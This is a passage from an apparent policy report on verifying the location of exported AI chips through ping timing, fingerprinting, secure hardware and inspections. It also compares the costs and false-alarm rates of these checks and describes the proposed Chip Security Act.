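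The verifier must also choose what signal speed to assume. Brass and Aarne's basic formula uses the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. But a cheat could send part of the message by radio or by laser between satellites, which is faster than fibre. A cautious verifier therefore uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. This makes the radius 50% larger.

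Suppose a chip registered in Singapore replies to a landmark there in 4 ms, and the verifier subtracts nothing for processing:

4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 km

The limit would be 400 km at fibre speed. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and the rest of mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. But Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore, so the reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore. This could matter if its owner had permission to use it only there.

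The same 4 ms reply is much less useful when a chip registered in Hanoi sends it to a landmark in that city. The Chinese border is about 140 km from Hanoi and the Chinese city of Nanning is about 325 km away, so both are inside the circle, even when it is calculated using fibre speed. The chip may well be in Hanoi, but the reply doesn't rule out Nanning.

The verifier could rule out China only if the chip replied within about 0.9 ms, or if the verifier knew that signing took most of the 4 ms. For example, if the chip needed at least 3.2 ms to sign, the remaining 0.8 ms would mean it was at most 120 km away, just short of the border.

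The table shows the slowest replies that would still rule out each place, with nothing subtracted for processing.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Slowest reply at 300 km/ms | Slowest reply at 200 km/ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 9.1 ms | 13.6 ms |
| Hanoi | Nanning | 325 km | 2.2 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Hanoi | Chinese border | 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |

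Brass and Aarne work through an example with real timing data. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes 9.3 ms, so at fibre speed the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48 ms. The chip could then be up to 4,848 km from Osaka, a range that includes China, and the authorities would have a reason to investigate.

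The first result depends on the assumed signal speed. At 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply from Tokyo gives a limit of 1,400 km, and Shanghai is just inside it. An honest company would therefore fail this stricter test. Brass and Aarne experimented with real timing data and expect such failures to be common at the vacuum speed, perhaps affecting more than half of the chips that should pass. In this case, a landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem.

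### Why only quick replies count

The holder of a chip can slow its reply by holding the message back or sending it on a detour, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. The chip also can't reply early, because it can't sign a random number before receiving it, as Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) point out in *BFT-PoLoc*. Their protocol checks the locations of computers in blockchain networks, where people have financial reasons to lie about them. If the landmark is honest, the delay it measures is either the true one or longer.

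A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far from a landmark, because the chip's owner can delay the reply. If a landmark in Shenzhen gets a reply after 40 ms, the chip might be in Singapore, or it might be in the next building with an owner who added the delay. The landmark could still catch a careless smuggler whose chip replied quickly, since a quick reply can prove that a chip is nearby. To confirm that a chip is where it is supposed to be, the overseer therefore needs a landmark close to that place.

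Networks are often slow for innocent reasons, so a slow reply is not evidence of smuggling. Brass and Aarne suggest setting a time limit for each landmark. Investigators could look into any chip that took longer, since it might be in a restricted country. Regulators could also have such chips slow down or stop working, which is known as geofencing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress warns in Semiconductor Engineering that a remote shutdown feature could create new security holes, but says a check that only reports a location adds little risk.

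Many older methods estimate a computer's most likely position instead of calculating a limit on its distance. These are easier to fool, because a cheat can add different delays for different landmarks and shift the estimate. Brass and Aarne cite research in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. When a method calculates a distance limit, added delays only make the circles bigger. AI Frontiers notes that this could reveal the cheating if the possible area grew to cover most of the globe.

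### Indirect routes and congestion

Honest replies are slow partly because cables don't run in straight lines and internet companies don't always choose the shortest route. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. The cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travels 11,050 km, which takes about 55 ms each way in fibre. A verifier who used the speed of light in a vacuum to convert that delay into a maximum distance would get nearly 16,600 km, a range that covers most of the planet.

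Detours can be much worse than that. In the data Brass and Aarne used, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

Congestion is easier to deal with because it varies from moment to moment. A landmark can send many pings and keep only the shortest time, since each signed reply sets a valid upper limit on the chip's distance. If twenty pings take between 4 and 30 ms, the chip must be within the distance allowed by the 4 ms reply. The design memo says twenty pings is typical. It also recommends repeating the check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Repetition can't correct for a permanently indirect route, because every ping takes the same detour.

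Measurements repeated over a long period can show changes in a chip's response time. If a chip has responded in 3 ms for a year and suddenly takes 20 ms, its owner may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider. Brass and Aarne therefore treat such a jump only as a reason to investigate.

Another way to account for indirect routes is to replace the physical speed limit with one based on measurements. Landmarks ping each other, and since the distances between them are known, the results show how far a message usually travels in a given time. The memo suggests drawing a curve with about 95% of the observed points below it and using it to convert times into distances. This makes the circles smaller, and fewer honest chips fail.

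The limit is then no longer certain, because about one pair of landmarks in twenty was farther apart than the curve allows. Someone with an unusually good connection could exploit this. Brass and Aarne worry about dark fibre, which is spare cable that companies rent out for private use. They estimate that a private line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line could let a chip be farther away than a curve based on ordinary internet traffic allows, but not farther than the 200 km limit, because light travels no faster in a rented cable than in any other.

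### Where to put the landmarks

Each landmark must be farther from restricted territory than the distance limit that an honest local chip can achieve. This is easy in North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, where Brass and Aarne think several landmarks per region would probably be enough. In eastern Europe, East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia, they propose one for each major city or subregion. They estimate a worldwide total of several dozen at most.

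The memo proposes concentrating landmarks in the countries that legally receive the most chips and near the borders of restricted countries. It also recommends placing them in data centres with a direct connection to the cloud providers that the chip owners use, because a provider may otherwise carry traffic over its own private network before handing it to the public internet, which adds distance.

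Landmarks should also surround the chip, because a single one limits its distance but not its direction. For example, if a chip is registered 100 km east of a landmark and the reply time shows it is within 400 km of that landmark, it could be up to 300 km east of its registered location or up to 500 km west. If a second landmark, 100 km east of the registered location, gives the same limit, the chip must be inside both circles. It can then be at most 300 km east or west of its registered location, and about 390 km north or south.

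Sheng and colleagues do this calculation for every direction and every landmark. If they trusted all the landmarks, they could use the smallest limit in each direction. Because a dishonest landmark could report a time that was too short, they discard a number of the smallest limits. This makes the result less precise, but a few dishonest landmarks can't falsify it.

That protection matters less if the landmarks are all in friendly countries. Brass and Aarne note that landmarks inside China would give more precise results there, but the Chinese military could physically access them. Export officials can mostly avoid this problem, because they only need to show that chips are in permitted countries. An agreement to limit training would also cover chips that are legally in China, so it would need landmarks there, perhaps under joint guard. According to the memo, China's internet filtering and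 network layout would probably cause longer delays and odd routes.

The equipment is cheap. Brass and Aarne estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though they call these figures extremely tentative. For 36 landmarks over three years, the total would be $270,000 to $810,000, which fits their overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years. These estimates cover the servers but not the staff to investigate every chip that fails the check, and those investigations are what make inspections expensive.

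### How accurate the method is in practice

Sheng and colleagues tested their protocol with 450 landmarks. They could verify that about 45% of honest computers were within 100 km of their claimed location, and about 95% within 1,000 km. A margin of 1,000 km is enough to show that a chip in Singapore is not in China, but Hanoi is too close to China for the same check to work there.

The memo describes this result as similar to a European study that achieved accuracy within 100 km using 80 landmarks. That comparison is generous, since more than half of the computers in the test by Sheng and colleagues weren't located to within 100 km. Brass and Aarne cite a better result, a median error below 10 km where landmarks are dense and well placed. But a median error means that half of the best guesses were off by more than that, and a best guess doesn't prove that the computer isn't farther away.

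Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's CSET that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal moving at the speed of light travels 32 km and back in 0.2 ms, and each additional millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance.

These results should be good enough for most export enforcement, except near borders. The memo says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing. Sheng and colleagues also did not test AI chips in large data centres, where firewalls and the relay through the CPU could add delays.

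An agreement to limit training would need accuracy much better than 32 km. Inspectors would want to know that a chip was in its declared data centre, and a circle with that radius could also contain a secret one. Brass and Aarne think the method might distinguish individual data centres if each city had landmarks at several sites.

### Why satellite positioning and IP addresses are weaker

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, can be accurate to about 3 metres, but whoever checks a chip's location has to trust the position the receiver reports. The receiver works out that position from the radio signals that reach it, and ordinary GPS signals are not encrypted, so a cheat can imitate them. Brass and Aarne cite one demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem.

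GPS also works badly indoors, and AI chips sit in metal racks inside large buildings. Receivers that resist false signals usually need extra parts, such as several antennas, and an AI chip has little room for them. The memo suggests that data centres close to a restricted border could supplement the timing check with authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system. The owner would have to install an antenna.

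An IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, gives a rough location because databases list where each address is in use, but it is even easier to fake. A chip in Shenzhen could send its traffic through a rented server in Singapore, and the overseer would see a Singaporean address. Brass and Aarne group this with positioning by wifi or mobile phone masts, and cite an attack on such a system that cost less than $120. The detour does not defeat a timing check, because the message still has to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back.

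Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, a co-founder of Caspia Technologies, describes a different approach in Semiconductor Engineering. Machines in a data centre regularly ping their neighbours, and if someone removes one, the others stop getting replies from it. This reveals less about the customer than a location does, but it would not detect a smuggler who moved the whole group together.

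### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can report

Nvidia already has some of the parts for a timing check. It announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A data-centre operator installs a small program, or agent, on each machine to send readings to Nvidia's cloud. Most of these readings, such as temperature, power use and memory errors, help with maintenance. The agent cannot change how the chips work, and Nvidia says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches.

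For each machine, the agent reports the serial number of every GPU and the machine's public and private IP addresses, according to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*. The list of machine details includes no coordinates. The dashboard can sort machines by "compute zone", which may be a data centre, a state or a country, but the operator creates these zones and assigns machines to them, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. An operator could therefore assign a machine located in Shenzhen to a zone called Malaysia.

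The service has a stronger identity check called attestation. The GPU signs its software measurements with a certificate stored on the device, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values every day or on request. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not where the chip is. Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the service can monitor an H100, which is from the older Hopper generation, but cannot confirm its identity this way.

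Nvidia has also built software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. An Nvidia official said its accuracy would be similar to that of other internet-based services.

The usefulness of a signal-delay check depends on where the servers are. A chip in Kuala Lumpur is about 13,700 km from Nvidia's headquarters in California, while Shenzhen is about 11,100 km away. Even the fastest possible reply from the chip in Malaysia to a server in California would leave Shenzhen inside the circle of possible locations. Nvidia would need servers near the chips and would have to time replies signed by the chips themselves.

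*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia presents the software as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its products for export audits, but it has not said when the requirement begins or which chips it covers, according to Voltgrid News. The software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

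## Why a location check can fail

A quick, correctly signed reply shows that whoever holds a chip's secret key is near the landmark server. To conclude that the chip is there too, the overseer has to assume that the key is still inside the chip, that nobody has altered the firmware, and that the landmark and the registry can be trusted. The check also requires a reply, which the chip's owner can prevent by unplugging a cable.

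### A stolen key

Suppose a company registers 1,000 chips in Singapore, copies their secret keys and sells the chips to a buyer in Shenzhen. It then loads the keys onto an ordinary computer in Singapore. When the landmark server sends a random number, that computer signs it with the right key and replies within a few milliseconds. The overseer concludes that all 1,000 chips are still in Singapore, and more pings would give the same result.

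The trick doesn't work without the keys, because the computer in Singapore would have to relay each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the real chip to sign it. That round trip takes at least 17 ms, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne doubt that a cheat could get close to that limit, because switching a signal from cable to radio or laser and back also takes time.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key theft the main security problem for remote location checks. They think today's chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable states, since nobody seems to have tested them rigorously enough. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key-protection system to resist advanced physical attacks. They warn that someone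 with the right laboratory equipment could potentially extract a key, but do not report that anyone has taken one from an Nvidia AI chip.

Each chip has its own key, so a thief who extracts keys by attacking the hardware has to repeat the attack for every chip. Each attack can be made harder with a dedicated security module, a small processor that stores the key and signs messages without releasing it. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's AI chips lack one and rely on a processor with broader duties. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened module for every high-performance data-centre chip.

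A module takes time to design, and chip companies may have to trade some performance for security. It could also be broken. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every such module they had got hold of.

### Sealed enclosures

A second defence is to seal the chip, or a whole server or rack, inside an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two main types in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible damage if someone opens it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and erases the keys or permanently disables the chip when the mesh breaks. This second type needs a battery to keep the sensors working if someone cuts the power.

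Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler, and CNAS thinks they could be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit. They would do little to reveal tampering with a chip smuggled into China, because no American inspector will be there to check the seal.

Enclosures have to let heat out while keeping tools out, and a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. They also make repairs difficult. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 28% chance of at least one failure in its first year. The owner would have to open the rack, which breaks the seal, or install spare chips at the start and leave the failed ones inside. Smaller enclosures would have failures less often, but engineers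 would have to tailor the design more closely to each type of chip.

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers could normally absorb a 1–2% increase in hardware costs, or 5% if regulations required it. Regulators would also need a standard to refer to, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that none yet covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips.

### Chips that never answer

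The chips in a training cluster have to communicate with each other, but not with the internet, so a buyer of smuggled chips may be able to evade a location check just by keeping them offline. The overseer then gets no reply, which is also what happens when a chip is broken, in storage, too old to support the check, or in a data centre that its owner has isolated for security.

Avellar and Grunewald add that the check cannot work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it would miss a diversion during shipping. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, a timing check would have shown only that the diverted chips had never reported.

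Under the proposed defence, the overseer would use a registry of the chips that should be replying and investigate any that don't. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with timing checks, then a video tour of the data centre, and in-person visits for the most suspicious cases. During the tour, the inspector would ask for unplanned actions, such as holding up a code, in case the company was sending AI-generated footage.

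Inspection visits can fail too. The Super Micro indictment alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at the dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. The strongest test would be to switch on a sample of the chips and have them sign a message, since a replica with a copied sticker could not sign one.

All this takes staff time, and many chips that stop responding will have innocent explanations. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, an honest company with 10,000 chips would remove about 45 a year. If the overseer accepted claims of breakage without proof, a dishonest company of the same size could sell about 45 working chips a year, so the overseer would have to ask for the broken chips.

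Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to present randomly selected chips in working order. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chips, identified by serial number, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, which leaves little time to bring them back from another country. This works for chips that are offline or too old for a timing check. If 5% of a company's 2,000 chips were missing, a random request for 50 would include at least one missing chip about 92% of the time. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

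Older chips need an update before they can take part in a timing check. Nvidia's location software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, though engineers have already built a basic prototype for the H100. Someone with smuggled H100s has no reason to install the update. Adding new hardware is even harder because engineers need physical access to the chips, and Scher and Thiergart point out that they would have to find them first. Most of the roughly 660,000 H100e that smugglers may have brought into China by the end of 2025 would therefore get neither the update nor new hardware.

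*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the longer verification features take to introduce, the more chips there will be without them. New chips could include an operating licence, which CNAS compares to a software licence. The chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed its licence, so an owner who ignored location checks could lose the use of the chip. But an honest owner whose renewal failed would lose it too.

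### Altered firmware

Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, would handle the signing. Altered firmware cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so it cannot fake a short distance directly. It could, however, leak the secret key or ignore an expired licence while still sending the overseer ordinary replies. It might also sign messages faster than the overseer thinks possible, so that an ordinary-looking reply could come from a chip farther away than the calculation allows.

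Firmware flaws are especially useful to a smuggler, who may be able to exploit the same flaw on every chip of the same model. Manufacturers defend against altered firmware with secure boot, which makes a chip run only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with known flaws. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical interference can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware, though designers can reduce the risk by having the chip repeat the signature check.

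CNAS proposes that the security module block any chip whose firmware is out of date, so owners would have to install each fix. The overseer would depend on the manufacturer to find flaws and sign the updates, so CNAS recommends that the US government also pay outside researchers to look for flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security of today's chips.

### Dishonest landmarks and false records

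A landmark server is an ordinary computer, and someone who takes control of it can make it report false times. The overseer would then see a plausible but false location for the chip. Brass and Aarne cite research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's estimated position by about 700 km. A shift that large would be enough to make a chip in Nanning appear to be in Hanoi, but not to make one in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

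Brass and Aarne recommend locking landmarks in caged racks and allowing them to run only the programs they need. Using many landmarks also helps, since an attacker has to control more of them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far more than Brass and Aarne's estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

Someone who can edit the registry may be able to defeat the check without touching the chips or the landmarks. They could replace a chip's public key with a decoy's, so that the decoy passes the check, or record a working chip as destroyed, so that the overseer stops expecting a reply. For an international system, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factories publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders could compare them. The tables would also reveal how many chips the factories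 made, which some companies may prefer to keep private.

### Fingerprinting the chip itself

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical behaviour, so that there is no key to steal. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike, and the differences slightly affect the timing of their many processing units. Tee and Happel's program makes these units race to read a shared counter and add one to it, so the number each unit reads shows its place in the order. After many rounds, the program combines these numbers into a fingerprint.

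The server also sends a number called a seed, which sets small delays and selects which part of each unit joins the race. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling each chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the server would send an unused seed from that record, so a decoy could not pass by repeating an old answer. The server would then compare the result with the record and time the reply.

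Tee and Happel tested each of 24 Nvidia H200s ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They identified the chip 98.8% of the time with a single run, and 100% of the time when they used the closer match of two runs.

The 100% result has a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. That would mean up to 150 mistakes each time the overseer checked 10,000 chips. Look-alikes also become more likely as the number of chips grows, because 24 chips form 276 possible pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million.

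In practice, the server would know which chip was supposed to reply. It would need a rule for how far a fingerprint could differ from the record before the chip failed the check. A larger test would have to measure how often that rule rejected the right chip and how often it accepted a wrong one. If a test of 3,000 chips produced no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 false alarms per million chips.

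Tee and Happel say researchers also need to find out whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up, restart or move to another site. Registration could also be slow. Daily checks for five years would use about 1,800 seeds, and recording eight runs for each seed would take about 12 hours per chip. Unlike public keys, the manufacturer's records would have to be kept secret, because a decoy with a copy could look up the right answers.

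Timing may be the hardest requirement to meet. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but a location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. A cheat who could run the program 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide about 4,350 km of distance. Tee and Happel say the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip quickly enough. They suggest developing several different programs and keeping some in reserve.

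*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic. It can identify the model of GPU but not the individual chip, so an ordinary computer could not pass as an H200, but one H200 could pass as another.

### Smugglers and states

A smuggler has to defeat the check on many chips and still make a profit. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025. If extracting its key cost $10,000, that would add a third to the price, while keeping the chip offline would add almost nothing. Following up on chips that stop reporting may therefore do more against smugglers than better key storage, at least until chips stop working when kept offline.

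Brass and Aarne say that covert cheats, such as shell companies, call for "exceptionally secure" hardware or software. But they think an imperfect timing check would probably deter most such cheats if the overseer had a central registry and many landmarks nearby. Both claims can be true if the aim is to make smuggling riskier and more expensive rather than to stop it completely. Brass and Aarne compare the check to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

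States are much harder to stop because they have laboratories, physical possession of the chips and years to study them. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a 100-day run would take over 27 years.

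A state that wants to keep its cheating secret still has to avoid detection by inspectors, foreign intelligence services and whistleblowers. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures are enough in this case if they stop anyone from tampering with many chips unnoticed. They worry most that the state may have helped design or make the hardware and left a hidden weakness in it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during chip production, and argues for combining several.

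A state that openly leaves an agreement no longer cares about broken seals and could put thousands of experts to work on unlocking its chips. Petrie and Aarne say that only tamper-responsive enclosures that disable the chip would help, and that states can probably defeat the best ones available today. Nobody knows how much defeating them would cost per chip.

The cost of unlocking each chip matters because a state would need to unlock a great many for a frontier training run. A hundred unlocked H100s would be of little use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes protections against a state that openly tries to unlock its chips, and aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. One proposal is to place security circuits in parts of the chip that are difficult to reach.

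### How long secure hardware would take

The published estimates cover different amounts of work.

| Step | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a basic timing check | About 1 year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Develop a security processor and enclosure, then add them to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, plus 1 year to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
| Develop adequate hardware security for new chips | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
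| Replace older chips in frontier AI development with secure ones | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

Petrie and Aarne's figure is the sum of two periods. They roughly estimate that adding the protections to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. The older generation would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, secure chips would replace the older ones between 2030 and 2034. Replacement would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because the older chips would stay competitive for longer.

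Even then, the older chips would still work. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP does not rise when faster chips appear, so 10,000 H100s could reach it as quickly in 2034 as in 2026. An agreement with such a limit would have to account for the old chips for as long as they kept running.

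## What location checks cost, what they catch and what the law would require

Secure chips probably won't replace today's chips before the 2030s, so for now export officials have to choose among checks that work on ordinary hardware. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares these checks. Feldgoise explained the results in his interview with Tavenner.

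### Which methods pass CSET's test

The CSET researchers looked at five kinds of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to an inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which keep track of an owner's chips
- geolocation mechanisms, which work out a chip's position from satellites, from the networks it connects to, or from the timing of pings

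They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They think only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. They consider none of the other methods secure enough. For example, a cheat can fake GPS signals or a video tour. They think some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

Physical inspections pass even though the alleged Super Micro conspirators fooled inspectors with replica servers. An inspection's security depends on what the inspectors do on site, such as whether they have a sample of chips sign a message.

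The researchers recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. They see physical inspections mainly as a supplement to pings, especially for following up on suspicious cases.

### Why pings cost less per diverted chip

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what pings and physical inspections would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method could be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

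Testing so many scenarios is useful because nobody knows how much smuggling there is or how well smugglers would hide it. If one method had performed best only when smuggling was common, the result would be little help in choosing between methods.

An example with invented numbers shows why pings tend to be cheaper than inspections. Suppose a million exported chips are split evenly among 1,000 data centres. Ten of the data centres have secretly sold half their chips to smugglers, 5,000 in total. An inspection costs $20,000 per data centre and always detects a diversion.

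Visiting every data centre would cost $20 million, or $4,000 for each diverted chip found. A ping network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. If it flagged the ten dishonest data centres and ten honest ones with slow connections, visiting those twenty would add $400,000. The total would be $2.9 million to $12.9 million, or $580 to $2,580 per diverted chip.

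The difference grows when the overseer repeats the check. A second round of inspections would cost another $20 million, while the landmark servers can ping the same chips every day at little extra cost. Repetition matters because an owner who passes an inspection in March can sell the chips in April.

Pings would lose this cost advantage if there were very few sites to check, because a ping network has to be built before it can check any chips. Inspectors could visit ten data centres for $200,000. CSET found no scenario in which inspections were cheaper, probably because American companies export chips on a much larger scale than that.

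Feldgoise says pings still have serious limitations. A failed check gives investigators a lead, which they have to follow up. The bureau now gets its leads from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report their own violations, and overseas inspections. Location checks would add to these and could help the bureau write more targeted rules.

Location checks might also deter smugglers by making them spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise says nobody can know by how much. The simulation counted only the diverted chips that each method would detect, so it left out any smuggling that regular pings or the fear of a surprise inspection would deter. Feldgoise does not expect any method to stop smuggling completely, and he describes the aim of enforcement as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings.

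### How many chips an inspector has to check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of a company's chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 300 chosen at random. Each chip has a 99% chance of being present, so the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The size of the company makes little difference. A sample of 300 works about equally well for a company with 10,000 chips and one with a million, as long as 1% are missing in both. What matters is the share that is missing. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by that share gives the sample needed for a 95% chance:

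- 5% missing: about 60 chips
- 1% missing: about 300 chips
- 0.1% missing: about 3,000 chips

An agreement to limit training would need a larger sample, because inspectors would have to detect even a single hidden site. A site of 10,000 H100e would hold about 0.05% of the computing power produced so far. If all chips were equally powerful, inspectors would have to check about 6,000 of them, drawn at random worldwide, for a 95% chance of finding one that had gone to the site. They would also need a registry of every chip, since they couldn't select an unlisted chip for inspection.

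The sample has to be drawn at random from the full list of chips, even though this means more travel. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 data centres in the earlier example have sold all their chips, so that 1% of the million chips are missing. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing, but those 300 chips could be spread across almost 300 data centres. If the inspectors instead visit ten data centres chosen at random and check 30 chips at each, they have only about a 10% chance of visiting one that has sold its chips.

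A missing chip also doesn't prove smuggling, because chips break. If an honest company threw away 0.45% of its chips a year, the replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre, and kept no record of them, then after a year a sample of 300 would have about a 74% chance of including at least one missing chip.

### When most alarms are false

Pings can cover every chip, so they avoid the problems of sampling, but they produce many more false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the overseer pings a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 0.5%, or 5,000. The check flags 99% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

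- Real alarms: 5,000 × 0.99 = 4,950
- False alarms: 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950

Only a third of the 14,900 alarms are real, even though the check is right 99% of the time. Legitimate chips outnumber diverted ones by 199 to 1, so a 1% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real ones. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common smuggling is.

| Share of chips diverted | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
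|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29,700 | 9,700 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 495 | 9,995 | 5% |

The bottom row shows what would happen if location checks succeeded in deterring most smugglers. Nearly all the remaining alarms would be false, and investigators might start to ignore them.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 1%. Brass and Aarne think half of the honest chips could fail if the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. There would then be about 500,000 false alarms, and only 1% of all alarms would be real.

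Repeating the check helps if the errors are due to chance. A second ping at another time would clear 99% of the honest chips that failed the first, leaving about 100 false alarms alongside 4,900 correct ones. But a chip whose connection is always indirect would fail both times. The overseer would have to give that chip a closer landmark, or visit it once and record the reason.

Investigators can also look at whole data centres instead of single chips. If ten out of 1,000 chips at one site fail the location check, the cause is probably a local fault, but if 500 fail, someone may have sold them. Investigators would still have to find the cause, because a bad internet connection can make every chip in a building fail together.

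If each of the 14,900 alarms took two hours to resolve, the work would occupy about 16 people for a year, which a government could afford. AI Frontiers argues for accepting an imperfect check because early signs of suspicious activity let the bureau act faster and choose its targets better.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of check on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the bill covered high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090. Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

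The Trump administration was also interested in location verification. In its AI plan, the administration told officials to explore it, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, discussed the idea with Bloomberg in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*.

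A mechanism under the bill does not have to be a tracking device. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from July 2025, lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chips' approved destination
- periodic certificates from a company with American headquarters, or its subsidiary, saying that it can account for all its chips
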